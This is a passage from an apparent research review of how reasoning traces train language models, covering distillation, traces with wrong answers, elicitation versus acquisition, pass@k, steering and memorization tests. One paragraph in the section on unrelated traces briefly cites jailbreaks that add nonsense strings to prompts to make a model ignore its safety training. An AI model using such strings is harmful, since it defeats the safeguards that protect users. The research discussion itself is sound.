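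Correctness also mattered more on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The student scored 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. Every operation in Countdown has to be exact, so the student may learn less from a nearly correct trace.

Whether a trace's final answer is correct is a poor guide to the quality of its reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers from the Gemma teacher. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of those four, on a problem about choosing four courses from a list, counted the same three combinations three times and reached 9, which happened to be correct. This makes it less surprising that the OpenThoughts project gained nothing significant from filtering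 out bad answers.

### Style, checking and backtracking

If a student can learn from traces with wrong answers, it may need only the style of reasoning. Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested this in *Style over Substance* by having an ordinary model imitate the style of a reasoning model. They studied 17,000 successful traces and found that most followed four stages: framing the problem, exploring, verifying and combining the results. Phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if" marked the transitions between stages. They then prompted GPT-4o to follow the same stages and use the same kinds of phrases. This produced about 18,000 styled traces with right answers, which they compared with the same number of traces from DeepSeek-R1.

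| Student and training traces | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights: before training | 36.4% | 6.7% |
| Genuine traces | 68.4% | 23.3% |
| Styled traces | 64.2% | 16.7% |
| Styled traces, altered to end wrongly | 48.2% | 10.0% |
| Answers only | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights: before training | 76.8% | 16.7% |
| Genuine traces | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| Styled traces | 83.4% | 46.7% |
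| Styled traces, altered to end wrongly | 80.2% | 26.7% |
| Answers only | 78.8% | 20.0% |

The larger Qwen student scored 46.7% on AIME after training on GPT-4o's traces, while GPT-4o scored 16.7% with the same prompt. The student can't have copied this level of skill from GPT-4o, so the styled traces probably helped it make better use of abilities it already had.

The styled traces still contained real reasoning, though, and Lippmann and Yang say they don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. Their students trained on traces with wrong answers kept only about half of the gain on MATH, far less than in the study by Yu and colleagues. A likely reason is that Lippmann and Yang altered sound traces to end in a wrong answer, so the answer contradicted the steps before it. In Yu and colleagues' study, the wrong answers followed from a mistake in the steps, so a student could still learn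 that the answer should follow from the trace. This explanation matches Li and colleagues' finding that students do worst when the steps don't fit together.

Checking and backtracking are more than style if they change what the model does next. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied them in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30−25+3)×4. They trained two base models with 3 billion weights, one Qwen and one Llama, using the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

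Before this training, Qwen already checked results and abandoned failing attempts fairly often, while Llama rarely did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama. Gandhi and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned Llama on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when every solution in the fine-tuning traces was wrong.

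Length alone did not produce the effect. When the first set contained empty traces, or filler text as long as the real traces, Llama stayed at 30–35%. When the traces displayed all four behaviours the team studied, reinforcement learning made backtracking and checking more common, and made setting subgoals and working backwards from the target rarer. Without the specially written traces, Llama still improved at Qwen's pace after the team continued its pretraining on mathematical web text filtered for these behaviours.

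These results come from one game and two small models. The team identified behaviours by having another model classify the text, which can miss behaviour that isn't written out. For example, early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. It was presumably still checking each result, since it stopped at the right one.

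Polished solutions leave out most of the failed attempts and small steps found in traces. When Li and colleagues deleted every reasoning step and kept only the written-up solution, the student scored lower than before training. Training on short solutions from a public collection lowered its MATH score from 84.8% to 70.4%. The failed attempts and small steps may therefore be much of what makes traces useful. But the solutions are also shorter, and learning to write less may by itself lower a student's accuracy.

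An experiment with the training loss gives a hint about where in a long trace the useful material is. Yu and colleagues compared the standard loss for a token of probability p, −log p, with a simpler one, −p. The two push the weights in the same direction for each token, but by different amounts:

gradient of (−log p) = (1/p) × gradient of (−p)

The standard loss gives a token with a probability of 0.01 a gradient 100 times as large as the simpler loss does. Trained on short solutions averaging 426 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 37.4% with the simpler loss and 22.8% with the standard one. Trained on long traces averaging 9,062 tokens, it scored 40.5% with the simpler loss and 45.6% with the standard one. Yu and colleagues argue that unlikely tokens in short solutions are mostly noise, but that in long traces they often mark a change of approach that the student needs to learn.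 They did not test those tokens separately.

### Traces that belong to another problem

The student models discussed so far had all been pretrained on large amounts of text, and nobody can check ordinary written reasoning perfectly. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by training small models from scratch on mazes. Each model had about 380 million parameters and learned from 500,000 mazes on a 30×30 grid.

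The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and takes the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The log records each square that A* adds to the list and each one it finishes with. A program can therefore check every line of a student's trace. It rejects the whole trace if, say, one line records a step into a wall.

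The main student solved 79.9% of mazes of the kind it had trained on, and 97.7% of those solutions came with a fully valid trace. The link between correct routes and valid traces was weaker on harder mazes. In a separate run that limited the length of training traces, the student solved only 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces. Reinforcement learning could weaken the link further. For a student trained on another type of maze, rewarding correct routes raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

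The researchers then gave each training maze a trace from a different maze, but kept the correct route as the answer. A student trained on this data solved 83.3% of the mazes, slightly more than the student trained on matching traces, though none of its traces were valid. A student trained on routes alone solved only 10.0%, so the irrelevant traces helped a lot.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, tried the same swap on artificial school math word problems and got a different result. They generated the problems with iGSM, which records the quantities each step should use. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. They trained models with 124 million weights on problems of up to 15 operations.

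| Training traces | Mazes | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Word problems, exactly 15 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same problem | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| From another problem | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% |

On the word problems, training on irrelevant traces worked slightly worse than training without traces. The student trained on them solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. At fifteen operations, it barely beat the roughly 15% it would have scored by always answering zero.

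Even the student trained on the right traces did not always reach its answers by valid steps. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, well beyond its training, 31.6% did. About half of those traces were malformed or used undefined names. The rest looked fine and had correct arithmetic, but nearly all used the wrong quantity somewhere.

Some of these answers must have been lucky. At 23 operations, the student failed to write a valid trace for roughly 2,500 of the 4,096 problems but still answered 750 of those correctly. Guessing zero every time would have got about 370 right, so luck could account for perhaps half of these correct answers.

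### What a trace does when the model doesn't follow it

Oddly, even a trace from the wrong maze can help. The trace is unrelated to the maze in the question, so the student has to work out the route from the question itself, using its activations and the moves it has already written. The trace could help in at least three ways.

One way a trace about a different maze could help the student is by giving the network more room to compute. Later forward passes can read the activations of earlier ones, so the student could work on the real maze while writing about the other one. The extra passes add working space but no serial depth, because the tokens don't carry results from one step to the next. That may be why unrelated traces fail to help on long word problems, where each operation needs the result of an earlier one.

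Valmeekam and colleagues suggest another possibility, which they call speculative. For some tasks T there may be extra text A that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not A means anything to a reader:

P(correct | T + A) > P(correct | T)

Training might teach a model to produce text that looks like nonsense but affects its own behavior. Jailbreaks offer a precedent, since adding strings of apparent nonsense to a prompt can make a model ignore its safety training.

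The benefit might also come entirely during training. Learning to predict search logs, even for the wrong mazes, could teach a student how coordinates and neighbouring squares work, which could then help it find the route. Having the trained student answer without writing a trace would help test this.

The student seems to need traces that are consistently relevant or consistently irrelevant. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. *Position* (2025), which discusses the maze experiments, also suggests that a consistent pattern matters more than meaning. A student might learn to rely on traces that are always relevant and to ignore traces that never are, but if the two kinds were mixed, either approach would lead to errors.

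This can't be the full explanation for language models that already know how to reason in writing. Li and colleagues found that training on steps from other problems left their student well below its starting score, perhaps because it unlearned a method that had been working. But when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned an existing Qwen model with 8 billion weights on mazes, the results were largely the same as for the small models. So the kind of task probably matters too, along with what the student knew beforehand.

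An invalid trace can also contain useful information. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace and left the rest intact. The student learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal steps, so none of its traces passed the checker. It still solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for a student trained without traces. The scrambled block still contained all the names and numbers, and the student could apparently use them even though no reader could follow their order.

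### False facts and fluent traces

A trace with a false fact can still teach a sound procedure. Yu and colleagues give the example of the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. Each fraction equals (n+1)/n, with n running from 1 to 501, so almost everything cancels and the answer is 502. In one wrong trace, n runs from 2 to 502 and the answer comes out as 503/2. Apart from that slip, the steps of finding the pattern, writing out the fractions and cancelling them are correct. A student could learn these steps and still use the right range in the next problem.

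A fluent trace can reach the right answer without a sound procedure. In one iGSM problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (part of the intestine). The number of organs per manatee is the number of glands plus the number of ilea. A trace that added manatees and ilea instead would get the same total, so only a check on which quantities it used would reveal the mistake. A student that learned this rule would give wrong answers whenever the number of manatees per marsh differed from the number of glands per manatee.

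A student's traces may look well planned because of the traces it was trained on. Earlier researchers noticed that iGSM models calculate only the quantities the question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues found that 99.9% of their student's traces included only the needed quantities at 15 operations. When they trained another student on traces that calculated every quantity, the figure dropped to 40.2%.

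They also changed which quantity a problem asked for and left the rest of its text the same. Among correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations, this raised the share of traces with unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question. More than 90% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps, so the student had some ability to select the steps it needed. But the original test overstated that ability, because every question had asked for the quantity at the end of the chain.

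## Whether traces teach new reasoning or bring out what was there

Student models improve even when their training traces contain wrong answers or partly random digits, so they probably had much of what they needed before training. If so, training on traces is partly elicitation, which makes a model do reliably what it could already do some of the time. It does this by raising p(z | q), the probability of writing trace z for question q, for correct traces that the model already wrote occasionally. The alternative is acquisition, in which training gives the model an ability it lacked, so that it writes correct traces for problems it previously had practically no chance of solving.

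The simplest evidence for elicitation comes from the smallest training sets. LIMO's 817 problems can't cover all the number theory, geometry and combinatorics in a mathematics contest, so a student that does well after training on them must have learned most of that in pretraining. Even smaller changes can improve reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites one project in which a single well-chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning, and another in which a very small adjustment to the weights recovered 73–90% of a reasoning model's performance. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), researchers left the weights unchanged and trained one vector, a list of numbers added to the activations at a single layer. For many choices of layer, this recovered a substantial share of the gain from full fine-tuning.

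The thousand traces in the s1 set are long, though. They total 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million words, about as much text as 35 novels. Since the student succeeded with only that much text, the traces probably didn't supply the mathematical facts and basic operations, but the student could still have learned from them how to combine those facts and operations.

### Giving the base model more attempts

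If a model can already solve a problem some of the time, it should succeed when it gets enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, but 256 attempts give a pass@k of about 0.99.

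A test score averages, over many problems, the chance of solving each one at least once in k attempts, and the model that scores higher at k = 1 can score lower at k = 256. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt, while a trained version has a 90% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the expected score is 72% for the trained version and 2% for the base model. With 256 attempts, it is 80% for the trained version and 99% for the base model.

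Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, so the model had become more reliable on some problems but less likely to solve others even once in 256 attempts.

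Lucky guesses could inflate scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's traces for the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, where fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one trace had sound reasoning. The base model also overtook the trained model at large k on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

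DeepSeek's distilled Qwen student with 7 billion weights, trained on a teacher's traces, kept solving clearly more problems than its base model as k, the number of attempts per problem, increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that a student can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher, whereas reinforcement learning mostly made the base model's existing solutions more frequent. They tested only one distilled student, and it writes long traces, so part of its lead may come from doing more work on each attempt.

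### Combining known skills

A 2% success rate does not obviously count as already having an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k, the number of attempts per problem, were astronomically large. They limited k to 1,024 or less in most comparisons, but any limit is a matter of judgment.

Reliability also matters because long problems are made of shorter ones. If a model gets each half of a problem right 2% of the time, it gets both right about 0.04% of the time, and has only a 10% chance of solving the whole problem in 256 attempts. A model that gets each half right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 81% of the time. Training that took a model from 2% to 90% would look like it had brought out an existing ability if we tested the halves, but like it had taught a new one if we tested only the whole problem.

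Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can also learn how to combine functions. They wrote 25 functions with meaningless names that transform strings of letters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats, and func_15 puts each letter between « and ». Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives «a»«b», but the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b». The model had to predict the output without writing code.

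An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first wrote traces for single functions, with their definitions in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct traces and fine-tuned the model on them without the definitions, so it had to remember what each function did. In a second stage, it practised combinations of two functions, given only their names. The tests used functions that the second stage had left out.

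Reinforcement learning on these two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from about 5% to 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy on problems with three or more functions near zero. Before the two-function training, over half of the model's responses to three-function problems ignored the combination altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

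In this experiment, the trained model's lead on one- and two-function problems shrank as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On five-function problems, however, it widened from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning doesn't show up on common mathematics tests because base models already solve so many of the problems within k attempts that reinforcement learning can add little.

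Fine-tuning the model on its own correct traces for the same two-function problems worked far less well than reinforcement learning. Accuracy reached 15% on two functions, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never passed 2.6% on three, compared with 27%. This doesn't contradict the result for DeepSeek's distilled student, because that student learned from a stronger model, while the Llama model learned from its own traces and was bad at combining functions.

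In ordinary mathematics too, training on separate skills often doesn't teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models good at individual skills, but they mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% after reinforcement learning on these pairs and 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems.

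Learning to combine familiar steps is still different from finding a new way to solve a problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on arithmetic with scrambled symbols. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting value. The researchers first fine-tuned the copies on traces that worked forwards, backwards or in a mixture of both, and all three copies got about 80% right. During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only copy at about 50%, while the mixed copy passed 95% by learning which direction suited which problem. Neither single-direction copy discovered the direction missing from its traces. *OMEGA* found the same limit in mathematics, with scores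 near zero in most cases where a problem needed a new strategy.

### Steering a base model

Researchers can also look for unused abilities in a base model by changing its activations. Venhoff and colleagues tried to make base models reason like models trained to do so by steering them, that is, adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. They used a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds, roughly one for each type of reasoning step. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards writing that type of step.

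The base model then solved problems with the reasoning model running alongside. When the two disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a vector and added it to the base model's. They measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

share recovered = (steered − base) / (reasoning − base)

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 61.1% on MATH. Steering raised its score to 81.8%, about 60% of the way to the 95.8% scored by the version trained with reinforcement learning. Steering the same base model towards DeepSeek's distilled model, which scored 97.5%, raised its score to only 66.4%, about 15% of the way.

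Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of 76% for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for five models trained to imitate traces, one of which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two smallest distilled students showed essentially no recovery. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the kinds of step it already knows, whereas distillation also changes those steps or adds new ones.

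The choice of vectors mattered, since random ones left the steered model worse than the base model. But the reasoning model still decided where to intervene, so the base model was not reasoning this way on its own. The low figure for distilled students is also weaker evidence than the high figure for the others, because it could mean either that the students had learned new kinds of step or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, that the method failed to find the right vectors.

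Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and the student that DeepSeek made from it. They ran both models on the same traces, averaged each model's activations shortly before a trace backtracked, typically 8 to 13 tokens earlier, and subtracted that model's overall average. This gave a backtracking direction for each model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 would mean that they pointed exactly the same way.

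Adding the base model's direction to the student's activations made the student backtrack more, but adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model already represented something that tends to come before backtracking, perhaps a kind of doubt, and training on traces connected it to backtracking itself. Training therefore partly brought out what was there and partly taught something new. This also fits the results of Venhoff and colleagues, who recovered essentially nothing for the same pair of models, since the base model had a useful signal but not the behaviour. Ward and colleagues studied only this pair, and found that the direction and backtracking sometimes occurred without each other, so other parts of the mechanism remain unknown.

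### Reasoning data in pretraining

If fine-tuning only brought out existing abilities, its results would depend heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), a study led by NVIDIA, tested this by training models with 8 billion weights from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The baseline's training data contained only general text, mathematics and code. For three other models, reasoning data made up 20% of the tokens. One used the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples, another used a much larger and more varied collection of questions and answers, and the third used both.

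All the models were then fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The table gives average scores. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so the two columns are not comparable.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 26.6% |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | – | 34.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 55.0% | 37.3% |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1% | 46.7% |
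| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% |

Even with twice the fine-tuning data, the baseline scored below the weakest of the other models. Adding OpenThoughts to the larger collection made no difference immediately after pretraining but raised scores by about 4 points after fine-tuning, so pretraining can have benefits that tests of the base model miss. The gap remained after reinforcement learning, when the baseline scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and the model pretrained on both collections scored 45.2%.

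Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't fully replace reasoning data in pretraining. But pretraining used 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, while fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, or 24 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 each. Doubling the fine-tuning data would still supply less than a quarter as much. The advantage of including reasoning data in pretraining may come from its quantity as well as its timing. Either way, the models acquired something from that data, since they started from random weights.

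### Traces already in the base model

Many developers now train models on reasoning data before fine-tuning, as Akter and colleagues did. A recent base model that can reason may therefore have learned to do so from traces.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, give the clearest example. They supplied the first two tokens of the response, a full stop with a blank line and then "Okay", and let the base model Olmo-3-7B continue. Its score on MATH rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For an opening c and a continuation y,

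p(c, y | q) = p(c | q) · p(y | q, c)

Supplying the opening sets its probability to 1 without changing how the model continues from it. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In one run, it raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed later tokens much less.

By the usual standard, that is strong evidence of elicitation, but "Okay" works as an opening because the model has learned what kind of text follows it. In Olmo's published mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic traces open with "Okay". The researchers took an earlier version of the model and repeated a shorter mid-training with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. When they made this model begin with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on MATH, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. In another version of the data, they put "Okay" in front of short questions. When the resulting model was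 made to begin with "Okay", it wrote new questions instead of solving the one in the prompt, and its score fell to 0.2%. Mid-training doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because "Okay" already improved accuracy somewhat before that stage.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that lacked the word, accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one model started using "wait" regularly. Of 14 models made by fine-tuning such base models on traces, 13 did. Olmo-3 used "wait" at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining, but 4 times per thousand after mid-training. The base versions of MiMo, SmolLM3 and Qwen3.5 also use it regularly.

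A model can reason without writing "wait", and a base model that never writes it may still have seen millions of shorter worked solutions. The word is best treated as a sign that a model has seen long, self-correcting traces. By that measure, the older Qwen2.5 models, which Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues relied on heavily, seem to have seen few of them. Those studies have other problems, including that Qwen models may have seen some of the test questions. A base model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. The 32-billion-weight Qwen base that scored 61% in the steering study scored only 10.8% with the prompt format that Kou and colleagues used for it. A large gain over 10.8% could come mostly from learning to handle the prompt.

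A newer base model may already be able to reason because it learned to from traces in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning can then bring out what those traces taught. So finding reasoning in a 2026 base model is little evidence about whether traces teach reasoning, unless the researchers know what was in the pretraining data.

### Starting from known data

The clearest evidence that models can learn new reasoning from traces comes from small networks with no earlier training. Puduppully and colleagues trained models from scratch, so there was no existing reasoning to bring out, yet the models solved far more of the long word problems after training on matching traces than after training without traces. The models therefore acquired new reasoning, although only for a very narrow range of problems.

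Experiments disagree on what reinforcement learning adds to a known starting point. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, as they did for Yuan and colleagues.

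*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite for reinforcement learning, which did not improve a model's ability to combine operations when applied after fine-tuning. The test used a small programming language for grid puzzles in which the base model had no ability. The paper suggests that positive results elsewhere may depend on skills from pretraining, and recommends fine-tuning on examples that can't be solved without the full combination of operations. The results may differ because the symbol-rewriting model had already been trained on whole chains in pretraining.

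Using invented facts is another way to limit what a model can recall. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about fictional people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" After reinforcement learning on these questions, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights scored 56% to 131% higher than before on real questions of the same kind. Fine-tuning on solution traces generated by rules improved scores on the fictional questions but not on the real ones. The model may already have known how to link facts, though, because Qwen's developers had trained it on synthetic reasoning data.

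Akter and colleagues' baseline is closer to an ordinary language model. Its developers added no reasoning data to its pretraining, though its web text may have contained some. After fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning, it scored 72% on MATH, so a model can learn to write out good solutions without reasoning data being added to its pretraining. Olmo-3 allows a stricter test because its developers released both the data and the version from before mid-training. That version almost never wrote "wait" and scored about 0.1% on MATH in Kou and colleagues' measurements. Researchers could repeat mid-training with the traces removed, fine-tune the result on a teacher's traces, and compare pass@k before and after fine-tuning.

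## Tests that separate reasoning from memorised traces

Few research groups can retrain a language model with part of its data removed, so most judge what a model has memorized from its behavior. They change a problem the model can solve, cut a question short to see whether the model completes it, or give the model problems written after its training ended. Each of these tests misses some kinds of memorization, and a model can fail most of them for reasons unrelated to memorization.

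### What counts as memorization

In verbatim recall, the model has stored a particular text, such as the trace for 47 × 36, and reproduces it more or less word for word.

Template recall is looser. The model has stored a method for a recognizable type of problem, and it fills in the new numbers. A template for two trains travelling towards each other would work for any speeds and distances, but might give a wrong answer if one train stopped for ten minutes. Much of school mathematics consists of learning templates, and they are only a problem when a model applies one without checking that it fits.

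A model may also depend on a single training example. Measuring this for a problem x means comparing two copies of the model:

dependence on x = P(correct on x, after training with x) − P(correct on x, after training without x)

Suppose a model trained with 47 × 36 in its data answers it correctly 95% of the time. If a copy trained without that problem is right 90% of the time, the dependence is only 0.05, even if the first model can recite the whole trace. If the copy is right 20% of the time, the dependence is 0.75. This is the most direct measure of whether the model needed to see the problem, but it requires extra training runs unless researchers can trace the answer back to particular training documents.

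### Puzzles with one statement changed

The alternative that takes the least effort is to edit the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic of this test for models that answer correctly without writing any steps, and so could be either reasoning silently or recalling the answer. A model that keeps giving the old answer after the numbers change was probably recalling it. If the question is reworded without changing its meaning, a model that reasons should still get it right, while one that stored the original text may not.

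Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, turned this into a score using knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. If Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights", then Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben instead says "Exactly one of us is a knave", the roles swap, but trying each possibility still gives the answer. A program can generate, solve and alter such puzzles automatically. There are about 10^24 different puzzles with eight people, so no model could store them all.

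The score combines accuracy with consistency, the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

A model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a consistency of 0.6 scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. Out of 100 puzzles, it solves 80 but still solves only 48 of those after they are changed, leaving 32 that it may have memorized. At the same accuracy, a consistency of 0.95 lowers the score to 0.04. A model that solves only 5% of the puzzles can't score above 0.05 however it solves them, so a low score is evidence of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

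Ordinary mistakes also raise the score. A model that has a sound method but makes a mistake on one puzzle in five would have an accuracy and a consistency of 0.8, and would score 0.16 without having memorized anything. Comparing training puzzles with new ones helps, because such mistakes should affect both equally. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles of a given size. Among the puzzles they solved, both models were generally less consistent on training puzzles than on new ones. Ordinary mistakes don't explain that difference, so the models had memorized some of their training puzzles. On eight-person training puzzles, the score reached about 0.5.

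But the same models also got better at reasoning. As training went on, the Llama model's memorization score, consistency and accuracy on new puzzles all rose. The score and consistency can rise together because the score also depends on accuracy. If accuracy went from 0.4 to 1.0 while consistency went from 0.3 to 0.5, the score would rise from 0.28 to 0.5. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes too. GPT-4o mini, which had solved almost no eight-person puzzles, solved 52% of new ones after fine-tuning on 10,000 puzzles with answers but no steps. This suggests that the model did some silent reasoning, though it learned this from answers, and training on written steps generally gave higher accuracy.

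The result also depends on how the puzzle is changed. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell to nearly zero and the Llama model's memorisation score on its training puzzles rose to about 0.8. The models had probably learned from ordinary text that knights are honest, and ignored the new rule. This is a serious failure to follow the question, but it differs from remembering the answer to a particular puzzle.

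*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes only problems that a model always solves and rewrites each one in up to seven ways. It labels a problem "robust" if no rewrite lowers accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and "spurious" if any rewrite lowers it by 25 or more. Because the rewrites include typos and an added premise that makes the problem impossible, a "spurious" success may be fragile without being memorised.

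### When the old method stops working

Changing only a problem's names and numbers can expose a memorised answer but not a memorised template, because the template still works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for memorised templates with 279 of the hardest problems from MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, changing as little text as possible. Both variants have new answers, but the original method solves only the simple one.

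| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath, 13 billion weights: problems from MATH's training set | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath, 13 billion weights: problems from MATH's test set | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

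MetaMath, an older model built for mathematics, did well only on the original wording of problems from the public training set, as a model recalling particular problems would. OpenAI's o1-mini was no less accurate on simple variants of the problems than on the originals, so it can't have been relying on stored answers to them.

o1-mini lost 16 points on the hard variants of MATH problems, but those variants also require harder mathematics. It lost about 15 points on variants of problems from MATH's training set and 17 on variants of problems from the test set. If familiarity with the training set had caused the drop, the first figure should have been larger than the second. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorization.

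In one problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that all three sit together is 10/120, or 1/12. The hard variant requires the first presenter to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude got this right in half of 20 attempts. About a third of its mistakes came from treating the new condition as the old one and answering 1/12. The same model sometimes applied the new condition and sometimes didn't, so template recall is better described as a tendency than as all-or-nothing behaviour.

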